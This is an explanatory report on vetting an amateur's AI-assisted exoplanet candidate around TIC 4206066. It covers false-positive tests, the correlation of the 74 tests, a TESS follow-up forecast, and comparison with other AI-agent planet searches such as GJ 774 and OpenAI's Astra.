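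The exact times of the events would also help. Reused dips must coincide with the first signal at every second event, so a clear separation between the two patterns would rule out reuse. If their starting times are unrelated, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that their two-hour dips overlap at all. Other explanations, including noise, would remain even if reuse were ruled out. Starspots on a star that rotates once in 11 days could also dim it at this interval, but they would cause a smooth change over days rather than a dip lasting hours.

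Seven years of data can show whether the ratio of the two periods is really 3.5. The data span about 230 cycles of 11.13 days, from late 2018 to late 2025. If the second period differed from 3.5 times the first by just 0.01 days, its events would shift by 2.3 days relative to the first signal over that time, whereas dips reused from the first signal would stay in step with it throughout.

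## Tests for causes other than a planet

Two stars that eclipse each other can cause regular dimming every 3.18 days for seven years, just as a planet can. In his comments to Wright, Hardegree-Ullman called ruling out false positives "the biggest challenge with confirming planets". Astronomers use a fairly standard set of checks to do this, but no single check rules out every false positive.

### Eclipsing stars and blended light

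The simplest false positive is a target that is actually a pair of eclipsing stars. The shallow dip in TIC 4206066's light almost rules this out. Even the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, so one passing fully in front of a star with 0.868 times the Sun's radius would block about 1.4% of its light, roughly sixty times the 220 ppm estimated earlier. A companion star that grazed the edge of the disc could produce a 220 ppm dip, but on a 3.18-day orbit the eclipse would last about half an hour, rather than the two hours Rabtsevich reports.

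A blend is harder to exclude. If a faint pair of eclipsing stars lies in the aperture, the group of pixels that supplies the light curve, the steady light of the target dilutes their eclipse:

observed depth = eclipse depth × (light from the faint pair / all light in the aperture)

Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which a star five magnitudes fainter sends 1% as much light. If TIC 4206066 is of eighth magnitude, these neighbours could produce its dip:

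| Neighbour's magnitude | Its light, compared with the target's | Eclipse needed for a 220 ppm dip |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 0.16% | 14% |
| 16 | 0.063% | 35% |
| 17 | 0.025% | 88% |
| 18 | 0.010% | impossible (over 100%) |

The faintest star that could cause the signal is about magnitude 17.1, and an eclipse would have to block all of its light. A pair of identical stars would have to be brighter than about magnitude 16.4, because their combined light drops by at most half when one eclipses the other. The pair could be far behind the target and line up with it by chance, or it could orbit the target in a triple system.

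Astronomers can also misjudge the size of a real planet if it orbits a different star from the one they think. If TIC 4206066 had an unseen companion of equal brightness, a 220 ppm dip in the combined light would be a 440 ppm dip in the light of one star, and the planet's radius would be about 2.0 times Earth's instead of 1.4.

Some false positives involve no eclipse. Pulsations and starspots make a star brighten and fade, usually smoothly, so a program can fit a sine wave at the period of the dips to test whether it explains them. Stray light and thruster firings can make a star seem to dim, but they tend to affect many stars on the same camera at once, so checking neighbouring stars at the times of the dips will often reveal these causes.

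### What each check can exclude

**Odd against even dips.** If two stars eclipse each other in turn over a true period of 6.36 days, a search may treat both eclipses as the same event and report a period of 3.18 days. The dip is deeper when the hotter star is covered, so the program compares the average depth of the odd-numbered dips with that of the even-numbered ones. With the noise assumed earlier, the depth of each dip has an error of 67 ppm. For the 23 dips of TIC 4206066, the error on the difference between the odd and even averages would be about 28 ppm, so a difference of 84 ppm or more would be at least three times the error. Two stars whose temperatures are within about 9% of each other would produce a smaller difference and pass the test.

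If two very unequal stars cause the dips, the search finds the right period, and a shallower **secondary eclipse** should appear when the fainter star passes behind the brighter one. On a circular orbit, this happens halfway between the main dips. The planet proposed for TIC 4206066 could reflect at most about 2 ppm of the star's light, far too little for TESS to detect, so a visible dip at that point would count against a planet. The measurement error would be about 14 ppm, small enough to detect a secondary eclipse of 42 ppm. If a Sun-like star had a companion cooler than about 3,800 K, the secondary eclipse would be shallower than that after the same dilution as the main dip. Such a pair would escape both checks if it were faint enough and close enough to the target.

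**Position of the lost light.** A program averages the images taken during the dips and subtracts them from images taken just before and after. This leaves a small spot of missing light, which should be at the target star's position. For TOI 260.01, a candidate with a 13.475-day period, NASA (2023) measured an offset of 5.85 arcseconds from the star's catalogue position. That is 2.14 times the error, so the error was about 2.7 arcseconds, much smaller than TESS's 21-arcsecond pixels. An offset of less than three times the error usually passes, so in a case like this a star 8 arcseconds away could still be the source.

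**Gaia data.** Gaia, a European space telescope, measured the positions, brightness and motions of more than a billion stars. Its public catalogue lists neighbouring stars bright enough to cause the dip, although it can miss faint stars in the glare of a bright one. For many bright stars, it also gives the range over which the velocity varied. Even a companion of the lowest stellar mass on a 3.18-day orbit would make the velocity of TIC 4206066 vary by more than 10 kilometres per second. The catalogue also gives a measure of how well a single star's path fits Gaia's position measurements. A poor fit can indicate a companion that makes the star wobble.

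**Old sky images.** Stars drift across the sky, so a decades-old photograph may show what lies behind a star's present position. This works best for fast-moving stars. At 116 light-years, a star crossing our line of sight at 30 kilometres per second would move only about 7 arcseconds in 40 years, and the image of an eighth-magnitude star on a photographic plate can be wider than that. The 2021 discovery paper *TOI-2257 b* uses archival images in a related way, overlaying the TESS apertures on them to look for stars that could contaminate the light curve.

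Detecting companions closer than this requires high-resolution imaging, in which a large telescope corrects for atmospheric blurring or reduces it with very short exposures. Astronomers summarise the result as a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion they would have seen at each distance from the star.

### The false-positive probability

Programs such as TRICERATOPS combine many of these clues into one number. TRICERATOPS simulates possible causes of a dip and compares each simulation with the light curve. *GJ 238 b* (2024), a paper on a planet of 0.57 Earth radii, lists the scenarios:

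1. a planet transits the target star;
2. a companion star eclipses the target;
3. a planet transits an unseen star close to the target;
4. an unseen pair of stars close to the target eclipse each other;
5. a planet transits a known nearby star;
6. a known nearby star is an eclipsing pair.

Each scenario receives a weight, which depends on how common such arrangements are and how well they fit the data. The false-positive probability (FPP) is then:

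FPP = combined weight of scenarios 2 to 6 / combined weight of all six

A second figure, the nearby false-positive probability (NFPP), counts only scenarios 5 and 6. The program uses the actual TESS aperture and the real stars within 2.5 arcminutes of the target, according to *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023). If ground-based observations show that a neighbour's brightness stayed constant during a transit, astronomers can remove that star from the calculation.

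A validated planet usually needs a false positive probability (FPP) below 0.015 and a nearby false positive probability (NFPP) below 0.001. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates* (2026), a search of faint TESS stars, applies both thresholds but still lists as candidates some objects with false positive probabilities of 0.90 or more. The calculation draws random samples, so its result varies between runs. *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) averages 20 runs for each signal. One of its planets, TOI-2392.03, passed with a mean FPP of 0.0084.

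Better data can greatly change the FPP. For TOI-2257 b, a more precise ground-based light curve and a contrast curve together lowered it to about 9 in a billion. A strong signal also helps because it defines the shape of the dip more precisely. *Statistical Validation and Vetting of Exoplanet Candidate TOI 7475.01* (Escolà-Rodrigo 2026) reports an FPP of about zero for a signal 294 times the noise. The signal from TIC 4206066 was estimated at about 16 times the noise, so the shape of its dip is much less certain.

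High-resolution imaging seems to matter most for planets as small as the one Rabtsevich proposes. In *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation*, Yalçınkaya (2026) ran TRICERATOPS on 443 TESS candidates, then repeated the calculation without the contrast curve for the 264 that had high-resolution images. Of 68 planets validated with imaging, 72% would have failed validation without it, including all those smaller than 1.7 Earth radii. This result applies to one program and to stars that astronomers had chosen to image, but it suggests that TIC 4206066 will need a contrast curve before anyone can validate a planet there, however many tests an agent runs on the TESS data.

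Finding a second planet around TIC 4206066 would strengthen the case for the first. *TESS Discovery of Twin Planets near 2:1 Resonance* (2023) reports false positive probabilities of 0.002 and 0.003 for two planets of the star TOI-4342, and notes that the true probabilities are even lower because stars with several candidates have fewer false positives. Rabtsevich's 11.13-day pattern cannot yet provide that support, because it may be the 3.18-day dips counted again.

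### The 74 tests

Rabtsevich presented the 74 tests he ran with Claude Code as attempts to disprove his hypothesis. Wright, Darth Sahara and PCWPlus all mention the number of tests, but the only one any of them describes is the hidden-data prediction. A blended pair of eclipsing stars could also pass that test.

The three reports do not describe the other 73. They don't mention a comparison of odd and even dips, a search for a secondary eclipse, a measurement of where on the image the light was lost, Gaia data, old images or a false-positive probability. Rabtsevich may well have done some or all of this, since the software is public and a coding agent can run it. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Cowing, 2026) presents one suitable tool, a Python package that calculates vetting measurements and draws diagnostic plots. An agent cannot produce high-resolution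 images from TESS data, so someone has to observe the star with a telescope unless an archive already holds such an image.

The tests of TIC 4206066 all appear to draw on the same TESS measurements, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. If each test had an even chance of exposing a false positive, a false positive would pass 74 independent tests about once in 2 × 10²² attempts, but that calculation doesn't apply to tests that share data. If light from a neighbouring star contaminates the light curve, it affects every test that uses the light curve, and even 50 different timing checks would miss it.

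The standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements gives a feel for the loss:

effective number of tests = 74 / (1 + 73 × correlation)

If every pair of the 74 tests had a correlation of 0.1, the tests would provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, or about as much as two if the correlation were 0.5. The real correlations are unknown, and tests of different hypotheses can't be averaged as simply as this calculation assumes, but the total of 74 could easily overstate the evidence by this much.

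Using one agent also makes the tests less independent, because Claude Code may have reused the same routine for removing slow variations, list of dip times or mistaken assumption throughout. Rabtsevich responds to this kind of concern by saying that he checked the models' results against other models, which helps with coding errors but not with a contaminated light curve.

None of the three reports gives the number of tests that the signal passed. If the 74 tests were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of real planets, a real planet would fail three or four on average, and only about 2% of real planets would pass them all. Passing all 74 would therefore suggest that the tests overlapped heavily or had lenient thresholds.

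Rabtsevich told Wright that the pattern may turn out to have a cause other than a planet, and he does not treat the tests as proof of one.

### A documented comparison: GJ 774

Readers can learn much more when the checks are public, as they are in Tripp's October 2026 preprint on GJ 774, a pair of red dwarfs 42 light-years away. The brighter star, A, and the fainter one, B, are 17.6 arcseconds apart. Their combined light dips every 4.225 days by an amount equal to 365 ppm of A's light.

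Tripp discloses his use of AI in detail. He is a software engineer with no training in astronomy, and he wanted to test whether an AI agent could carry out a planet search with minimal human input. He gave brief, non-technical instructions to Hark, an agent system built on language models. Hark chose the sample, found the signal, wrote the code, ran the analyses and wrote the paper. Tripp says he has not independently checked the analyses and lacks the expertise to verify every technical detail.

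Hark started from 38,746 threshold-crossing events recorded by NASA's software but missing from lists of known candidates. Automatic cuts reduced these to 379. Hark then examined the light curves of five signals from red dwarfs and kept the strongest. A signal chosen this way is likely to look better than it is, so the most valuable evidence is the successful forecast of the 2026 dips.

The real dip was 304 ppm deep, while the deepest dip in 100,000 scrambled versions of the 2026 data was 264 ppm. The probability of such a dip arising by chance is therefore below 3 in 100,000. Allowing for the five signals examined raises that limit to 1.5 in 10,000, and allowing for all 379 raises it to 1.2%. A second light curve, which Hark extracted from the full-frame images, gave a weaker result. In that test, 14 of the 100,000 scrambled versions had a dip as deep as the real one, which gives a probability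 of about 5% after allowing for all 379 signals. Tripp considers five the right number to allow for, but readers who prefer 379 can calculate the probability with that number. The same calculation can't be done for TIC 4206066 without knowing how many signals Rabtsevich rejected.

The tests for eclipsing stars came out well:

- Odd dips are 353 ± 39 ppm deep and even dips 359 ± 42 ppm.
- Halfway between the dips, the depth is −20 ± 27 ppm, which is consistent with no secondary eclipse.
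- Gaia's velocities limit any 4.2-day swing to 1.4 kilometres per second for A and 2.0 for B. A companion star would cause at least 17 and 23.
- The pair moves 0.86 arcseconds a year, so photographic plates from 1979 to 1995 show the sky now behind it. They contain no star of magnitude 18.5 or brighter close to the pair's present path. Even a total eclipse could produce the dip only on a star of magnitude 17.8 or brighter.

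Hark also found that TESS never fired its thrusters within two hours of a dip, and that 120 other stars in the same part of the sky did not dim at those times.

The position of the missing light does not clearly show which star dims. The two stars are less than one TESS pixel apart, and in NASA's combined difference image the missing light is 10.8 ± 2.9 arcseconds from A, at a point that matches neither star. Hark therefore tried to separate the two stars' light. B is about a third as bright as A, so a planet orbiting B would have to dim B by 1,089 ppm to cause the dip. The measured dimming of B is 109 ± 115 ppm, which strongly favours A as the source. In the 2026 data, however, 40% of the missing light appears at B's position, which Tripp cannot explain. He puts the chance that A is the source at 59% to 97%, depending on the assumptions.

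TRICERATOPS, which Hark ran without this comparison of the two stars, divides the probability as follows:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Planet orbits A | 0.526 |
| Planet orbits A, and a background star adds light | 0.164 |
| Planet orbits A, which has an unseen companion | 0.049 |
| Planet orbits an unseen companion of A | 0.043 |
| Planet orbits B | 0.214 |
| Two stars eclipse each other | 0.005 |

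The bottom three rows count as false positives, and their probabilities add up to an FPP of 0.26. Row five alone gives an NFPP of 0.214, more than 200 times the threshold. Tripp therefore does not call the planet validated, even though TRICERATOPS gives a 99.5% probability that a planet around some star causes the dip. That figure assumes the dip is astronomical, because the program has no scenario for instrumental errors. The FPP also depends on the assumed frequency of each arrangement. Changing those assumptions by up to a factor of three gives FPPs from 0.08 to 0.55.

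High-resolution imaging of A might have narrowed this down, and a public archive listed one such image. Hark checked the file and found that the telescope had been pointing at B. The coordinates were 0.33 arcseconds from B, and the recorded brightness matched B's. Without that check, the analysis would have excluded companions around the wrong star.

Hark deserves credit for catching such an error, but some of its checks were second versions of its own calculations. Tripp concedes that these are "not fully independent" because the same AI produced both versions. He gives more weight to agreement with NASA's own analysis and with published tools. Those tools also need checking, because one part of exoVetter returned physically impossible values, and Hark left it out.

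Tripp also reports choices that Hark made after seeing the data. For instance, Hark dropped one dip because of stray light. One search program ranks the 4.225-day signal first with a setting chosen after inspection, but third otherwise. Such choices are common in data analysis and can bias a result unintentionally. Tripp has released the data and scripts, so an astronomer can undo these choices and see what changes.

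TIC 4206066 could still be easier to validate than GJ 774, where the main obstacle is a bright companion in almost the same pixel. TIC 4206066 may have no comparable companion. If Gaia shows no neighbour bright enough to affect the result, and a contrast curve reveals no close companion, its FPP could be far below 0.26.

ExoFOP used to take open submissions of community candidates, as MIT's page describes. Tripp notes that since August 19, 2026, ExoFOP has accepted such candidates only after peer-reviewed publication. A preprint like his is therefore not enough to get a signal a CTOI number.

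## The November 2026 observation and what confirmation would take

Rabtsevich and his agents ran all their tests on measurements that already existed when he chose the star. NASA scheduled TESS to collect new ones from October 31 to November 26, 2026.

### How the star got onto the target list

Rabtsevich sent his results to MIT and asked for measurements of the star every two minutes. His request went through the Director's Discretionary Targets programme, which reserves places for stars chosen outside NASA's regular competition for observers. Darth Sahara gives the request's number as 100, and MIT's public list has an entry with that number under Rabtsevich's name, for one star to be measured every two minutes. The entry describes the star as a nearby K-dwarf, an orange star somewhat smaller and cooler than the Sun.

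Three parties review each request: the mission's principal investigator, a science expert the investigator selects, and the team that operates the telescope. They check that the star will fall on one of the cameras' detectors. MIT's instructions don't set a scientific standard for targets.

Proposals are normally due six weeks before a sector begins, which for Sector 110 was September 19. Rabtsevich probably missed that date. If he started using Jev when it launched on September 16 and spent two weeks on the search and the tests, he finished around the end of the month. MIT accepts late proposals up to two weeks before a sector begins if the applicant explains the circumstances. By October 9, Wright reported that the request had succeeded.

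He had little competition. MIT allows up to 500 discretionary stars per sector at two-minute cadence, and another 200 at 20 seconds. The eight active programmes for two-minute data cover nine stars in total, and seven of the eight came after his. In February 2026, the TESS Users Committee (2026), which advises the mission, described the discretionary programme as "regularly undersubscribed".

Approval is therefore weak evidence for a planet. An expert looked at the proposal and did not find it absurd, but nobody at MIT has reported repeating the analysis, and the place might otherwise have gone unused. The words "planet candidate" in MIT's list come from the programme's subject line, which Rabtsevich presumably wrote. A TOI number would be much stronger evidence, because MIT's vetters examine the signal itself before they assign one.

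### What the request changed

Rabtsevich's request for TESS to be "positioned" to observe the star, which Wright reported, did not move the telescope. NASA's guide for proposers listed Sector 110 with the same dates in July 2025, and the centre of the field in that plan is within a hundredth of a degree of the one in MIT's *Observation Sector 110*. TESS occasionally leaves its schedule for a single object, as it did for the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, but the Users Committee wants a high bar for such campaigns.

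TESS would have recorded TIC 4206066 anyway, in the full-frame images it takes every 200 seconds. The star may already have been on the list of two-minute targets. The mission publishes those lists only one or two weeks before a sector begins, and sometimes later, so Rabtsevich could not have known whether it was listed when he applied.

The faster cadence collects no extra light, and the same cosmic-ray filter discards the highest and lowest of every ten exposures in both kinds of data, so two-minute data do little to make the dip easier to detect. With the noise assumed earlier, they would not show the edges of the dip either. Each two-minute point would still have an error of about 180 ppm after averaging eight dips, nearly as much as the estimated depth of 220 ppm. With less noise, two-minute data could show the edges better than 200-second images, which blur the roughly two and a half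 minutes a planet of 1.4 Earth radii would take to move fully onto the star's disc.

The improvement over the older data is larger. In 2020, TESS still took full-frame images every 10 minutes, according to MIT. Unless someone had selected the star for faster measurements, each two-hour dip has four images in the 2018 data and twelve in the 2020 data, compared with 60 measurements now.

The request also guarantees a standard light curve and a transit search by NASA's software. The basic processing of full-frame images stops at calibration, although NASA makes light curves from them for many stars. Fausnaugh, Burke and Wohler (2020) count 156,217 such targets in Sector 14, including 31,175 selected because they were nearby or bright in the infrared. A star 116 light-years away might well have qualified.

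NASA's transit search could matter more than the cadence. If the software detects the dips, it will also produce a validation report with several checks that press coverage of the 74 tests doesn't mention, such as whether odd and even dips match and where the missing light came from. Neither Rabtsevich nor his agents would have taken part in that analysis. MIT's vetters could then give the signal a TOI number without waiting for him to publish the peer-reviewed paper that ExoFOP now requires of outsiders.

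### The public forecast

In the week of October 5, more than three weeks before the observation began, Rabtsevich posted the expected times of the dips on Zenodo. The calculation behind such a list is simple. Shporer and Drori (2026), in *Scaling-up autonomous scientific discovery*, a catalogue of TESS transit times, give the standard formula:

time of transit n = reference time + n × period

Sector 110 lasts 26 days, long enough for eight dips, or nine if the first comes very early.

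The forecast is a better test than the hidden-data predictions, which Rabtsevich made after he had seen all the dips. The November measurements did not influence his choice of star or methods, or the fitted period. Zenodo also records the date of each upload, so readers do not have to trust his memory of what he predicted.

Fixing the times in advance also makes a chance match less likely. Random noise has about a one-in-30,000 chance of reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 at a time chosen beforehand, compared with one in 800 when a dip anywhere in the cycle counts.

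Even when the times of the dips are predicted, an analyst can try several ways of removing the star's slow variations and keep the one that gives the clearest dip. Forecasters can prevent this by also stating in advance the expected depth and duration, the uncertainty in the times, and the software they will use.

### How the error grows

An error in the period adds up from orbit to orbit, while an error in the reference time stays the same, so the two combine as follows:

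forecast error² = (reference time error)² + (number of orbits × period error)²

Orbits are counted from a reference time near the middle of the data. From the middle of Sector 98, in early December 2025, to the middle of Sector 110, the star should go through about 107 cycles. Each second of error in the period therefore shifts the forecast time by nearly two minutes.

The period reported in the press, 3.18 days, is rounded far too coarsely to time the November observation. The unrounded period could be anywhere from 3.175 to 3.185 days, and an error of up to 7.2 minutes per orbit adds up to almost 13 hours by mid-November. Readers who want to check the result need the times on Zenodo or their own fit to the data.

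The older observations help a lot. The table again assumes that a program can time each dip to within 15 minutes, with eight dips in each older set and 18 in Sector 98.

| Forecast for | Error using Sector 98 alone | Error using all three sets |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.2 hours | 4 minutes |
| November 2027 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| November 2030 | 6.4 hours | 7 minutes |

With all three sets, the error in the period is about 0.4 seconds. That is plausible for data of this kind, because Tripp gives the period of the GJ 774 signal with an error of 0.00001 days, or 0.9 seconds, from eight sectors. But the small errors in the right-hand column are valid only if the 2018 and 2020 dips are real. If those dips were noise that happened to line up, the fitted period would be wrong by more than its stated error, and the true dips of November 2026 could fall hours from the forecast.

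### What the November data could show

Timing the new dips adds an error of about five minutes to the average of eight. With the forecast's own error of four minutes, an offset of up to about 20 minutes would not be surprising.

If dips of about 220 ppm appear within that margin of the predicted time, noise is no longer a serious explanation, and the signal will have kept a steady period for eight years. But a faint pair of eclipsing stars would also produce dips on time. If the initial probabilities were 50% for a planet, 30% for an eclipsing pair and 20% for noise, dips on time would eliminate noise and raise the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%, leaving their ratio unchanged. The dips of GJ 774 also arrived on time, and Tripp still could not validate a planet there.

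The extra dips would sharpen the signal only slightly. Going from 23 to 31 raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 16%.

The new dips could come on time but be shallower than expected. A modest drop in depth would be normal, because a signal picked from 126,000 stars probably looks somewhat stronger in the discovery data than it really is. If the new dips are half as deep as the old ones, the planet is about 30% smaller than Rabtsevich calculated, or part of the original signal was noise.

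A real planet can transit hours earlier or later than predicted if the ephemeris is imprecise, as HD 1397 b did. An error in the period would shift all the November dips by nearly the same amount. If some came early and others late, another planet might be pulling on the first one.

Any explanation for a dip that misses the predicted time needs its own test, because accepting a dip at any time means searching the whole cycle again. The obvious test is whether one corrected period fits all four sets of data. If it does, Rabtsevich could publish a second forecast and test it when TESS next observes the star. He would have to apply again for two-minute data after a year, because discretionary programmes do not renew automatically.

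Finding no dips would be the most decisive result. The average depth of eight dips should have an error of about 24 ppm, so a real dip of 220 ppm would be hard to miss. Even with twice the noise, it would reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 about 95% of the time. Before rejecting the planet, an analyst would need to check that the data were usable at the predicted times and that the forecast had no arithmetic errors. Changes in a planet's orbit can stop its transits, but rarely from one year to the next.

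### Data release and results so far

No news report or paper had given a result by December 6, 2026. Rabtsevich promised to post the outcome on X, so it could appear there before the press reports it.

The full-frame images arrive first. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the archive, now adds them about once a week during a sector, according to its status page. The two-minute files usually follow shortly after the last images. NASA requires all data from a sector to be in the archive within two months of the sector's end and says they typically arrive within one. The Sector 110 data should therefore arrive around December 26, 2026, and are due by January 26, 2027.

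The first test of the forecast may therefore use the ordinary images instead of the measurements that Rabtsevich requested. Anyone with the predicted times can run this test, so someone else could publish the result before he does.

### Finding out which star dims

If the dips occur when predicted, the next step is to show that they come from TIC 4206066 and not from a neighbouring star. Astronomers would normally begin with a ground-based telescope.

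Such a telescope would have great difficulty seeing the dip itself, because a 220 ppm loss of light is only 0.00024 magnitudes. Alton (2025), in *TOI-4146 (Transiting exoplanet)*, recorded a transit of another TESS candidate with a 16-inch telescope and measured a depth of 0.0032 ± 0.0008 magnitudes. That error is more than three times the dip expected from TIC 4206066.

The neighbours are much easier to check. A fifteenth-magnitude star would have to lose 14% of its light to produce the signal, about 50 times the dip that Alton measured. An observer can photograph the field before, during and after a predicted dip and compare each neighbour's brightness across the images. If a neighbour dims by the required amount, it explains the signal. Any neighbour that stays constant can be ruled out. If they all do, the dip probably comes from the target or from something too close to it for the telescope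 to separate the two.

These observations depend on a precise forecast of when the dips will occur. From one site with nine-hour nights, roughly one dip in five falls entirely in darkness with at least an hour of darkness before and after it, or about one every 16 days. TESS points almost directly away from the Sun, so the stars it watched in November are up for most of the night in that month and stay observable for several months.

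High-resolution imaging, which Yalçınkaya found essential for validating planets this small, can reveal objects close to the star. At 116 light-years, one TESS pixel spans about 750 AU, while a large telescope that resolves 0.1 arcseconds can separate objects 3.6 AU apart. The imaging could therefore reveal most companion stars on wide orbits, unless they are too faint.

Companions closer than that should show up in the star's spectrum. Two ordinary spectra can reveal whether a star is circling TIC 4206066 every 3.18 days, because even the lightest star would change TIC 4206066's velocity by kilometres per second. The spectra should be taken 1.6 days (half an orbit) apart, a quarter of an orbit before and after a dip, when the velocities differ most. A second set of spectral lines would point to another star in the same light, even if its orbit were too slow to produce a visible change in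 velocity.

With these results, astronomers could recalculate the false-positive probability and perhaps validate the planet. The star is bright enough that none of the observations is technically difficult, but someone with telescope access has to choose it over many other candidates.

### Measuring the mass

A mass measurement would connect the planet to the star directly. Planet and star orbit their common centre of mass, and their speeds are in inverse proportion to their masses:

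star's speed = planet's speed × (planet's mass / star's mass)

At about 6 million kilometres from the star, the planet would orbit every 3.18 days at roughly 139 kilometres per second. The press reports do not give the star's mass, but 0.88 times the Sun's would fit an orbit of that size. An Earth-like planet of 1.4 Earth radii would have about 3.5 Earth masses, more than its volume of 2.7 Earths suggests, because gravity compresses the interior of a larger planet. Its mass would be 0.000012 times the star's, so the star would move at 1.7 metres per second, about a brisk walking pace.

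The answer depends on what the planet is made of:

| Composition | Mass (Earth = 1) | Star's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock without an iron core | 2.7 | 1.3 m/s |
| Rock and iron in Earth's proportions | 3.5 | 1.7 m/s |
| 70% iron | 4.7 | 2.2 m/s |

A planet with a lot of water would be lighter still and could bring the wobble down to about 1 metre per second.

The best instruments can measure this. HARPS, a spectrograph in Chile, has reached a precision of about 1 metre per second on bright, quiet stars, and ESPRESSO, a newer spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope, does better. In 2024, astronomers using ESPRESSO reported a planet orbiting Barnard's Star every 3.15 days, with a wobble of only 0.55 metres per second. Bright stars are easier to measure because more light gives more precise positions for the spectral lines. Vanderbilt University's *TOI-7166 b* (2025) recommends that planet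 for a mass measurement because its star is relatively bright. TIC 4206066, at about eighth magnitude, should be bright enough for HARPS to reach its usual precision in about 15 minutes.

One good measurement is not enough, because the wobble is similar in size to the error. For measurements spread evenly over the orbit, the error shrinks roughly as follows:

error in the wobble = error of one measurement × √(2 / number of measurements)

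To measure a wobble of 1.7 metres per second to within 20%, astronomers would need about 18 measurements with errors of 1 metre per second, or about 73 with errors of 2. The transits already give the period and the times when the star should be moving towards or away from the Earth, so only the size of the wobble remains to be found. If the wobble repeats every 3.18 days in step with the dips, a background pair of eclipsing stars is no longer a plausible cause of the dips.

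The star may be the harder limit. Gas rising and sinking on its surface, and spots crossing its disc as it rotates, can look like velocity changes of a metre per second or more. If the 11.13-day pattern came from rotation, spots could also cause velocity signals at a half and a third of that period, 5.6 and 3.7 days. Observers could confuse the 3.7-day signal with one at 3.18 days in a short run of measurements, so they would have to spread their spectra over several weeks and track the star's activity at the same time.

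## Other amateur searches of the sky with AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, several other amateurs reported searching telescope archives with AI agents. OpenAI publicised two searches for planets, and the volunteer project Wanderers published the results of another, which found no planets. Three people using Claude also found a possible dwarf planet in the outer solar system. The four searches received very different amounts of outside checking.

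### Two planet searches with OpenAI's tools

OpenAI made the two planet searches public on November 24, 2026, in the blog post *Searching for distant planets with Astra*. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, carried out one search. Ethan Byrd, founder of the email infrastructure start-up Primitive, carried out the other.

Bond had Codex build a program from published methods of finding transits. According to 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026), a detailed Chinese retelling of the post, he then tested and revised the code repeatedly. The program ran two AI agents, one to scan light curves for suspicious signals and the other to examine those signals more closely. Bond applied it to about 100,000 stars in Kepler's public data and got more than 200 signals. Ten came from already confirmed planets, which he took as evidence that the program could find the right kind of signal.

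Ten is hard to judge without knowing how many planets the program could have found. Kepler's original targets, roughly 200,000 stars, have more than 2,500 confirmed planets. A random half of those stars would have over a thousand, so a program that found ten would be missing about 99%. Bond probably searched different stars. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute, a California research organisation that studies life beyond Earth, said in OpenAI's post that citizen scientists with AI could help explore a supplementary Kepler catalogue, which covers many stars outside the original target list. Astronomers have presumably searched those stars less, so ten may be most of the known planets around them.

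The share of known planets that Bond's program recovered would be more useful than the count. A professional Kepler search recovered 98.8% of the planets already confirmed, according to its abstract on the Behind the Black blog page *Do Kepler’s sunspot drawings tell us the length of the solar cycle*. Even if Bond's program found every known planet in its sample, a result of ten out of ten would only show, at 95% confidence, that it finds at least 74% of such planets, and would give little idea of how many of the other 190 or so signals are false.

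Two stars stood out, KIC 5689121 and KIC 6691030, both named after their entries in the Kepler Input Catalog. KIC 5689121 is cooler than the Sun and about half as wide. It dims every 13.8 days, and a planet that caused this would be about 2.4 times as wide as the Earth. The formula for transit depth gives a dip of about 1,900 ppm, almost nine times the estimate for TIC 4206066. The 13.8-day period would be suspicious in TESS data because TESS orbits the Earth every 13.7 days, but Kepler orbited the Sun and had no such cycle. KIC 6691030 is fainter and dims every 4.8 days, which would fit a planet smaller than Neptune.

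Bond sent his results to an astronomer at the SETI Institute. The astronomer searched separately and found the same two signals, according to 日本時事新聞's *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (2026), a Japanese report on the post. If the astronomer used different software, a bug in Bond's program is an unlikely cause of the signals. Rerunning Bond's program would show only that it gives the same output twice. It is unclear from the press summaries which of these the astronomer did.

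A second search of the same Kepler data cannot exclude a blended pair of eclipsing stars. Stars from the supplementary catalogue would need particular care because Kepler normally sent down only the pixels around its chosen targets. A star outside the target list therefore has a light curve only if it lies near a target, and that target's light can spill into the measurement. Gajjar called the first checks encouraging and expects more answers from follow-up observations. 송 (2026) notes in a Korean report, *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*, that confirmation takes months to years.

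Byrd worked on a far larger scale, analysing data on about 19 million stars from TESS and other public archives. After trying several AI models, he chose OpenAI's Astra for the job. Astra reviewed published search methods, wrote the search software and worked on the signals it found. The first round left 49 candidates.

Byrd's 49 candidates from 19 million stars amount to one for every 390,000 stars. Wanderers found one strong repeating signal for every 87 stars. At that rate, Byrd's sample would have produced about 220,000 signals. The two samples contain different kinds of stars, but Byrd's filters must have removed nearly everything. The value of the 49 candidates depends on how good those filters were and on the signal-to-noise ratio they required. Assuming 10,000 independent trials per star, as before, random noise would produce about 54 false alarms at a threshold of 6.2, which is more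 than the 49 candidates listed. At a threshold of 7.1, it would produce about 0.12.

The summaries of OpenAI's post by 凤凰网 and 日本時事新聞 mention an outside search only for Bond's two signals. Byrd's candidates involve more stars, but they have less support than Bond's signals until someone reports a check of them.

### An empty result from Wanderers

Wanderers took the 1,998 stars of its pilot from the part of the northern sky that TESS watches longest. It designed five layers of checks, with the cheapest first:

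1. A program searches public light curves for repeating dips and for single dips, which a planet on a long orbit could cause. It sets known planets aside.
2. Automatic checks remove pulsating stars, eclipsing pairs and faults in the data.
3. A pixel check shows whether the target star or a neighbour lost the light.
4. Two AI agents vet each remaining signal independently. A stronger model reviews the verdicts and breaks ties.
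5. Astronomers examine whatever is left.

No signal from the pilot reached the astronomers. Of the 23 strong repeating signals, 17 came from pulsating stars, whose regular pulsations can look like the signal of an orbiting planet. Three were faults in the data. The other three were an eclipsing pair of stars, light from a neighbouring star and a set of inconsistent dips.

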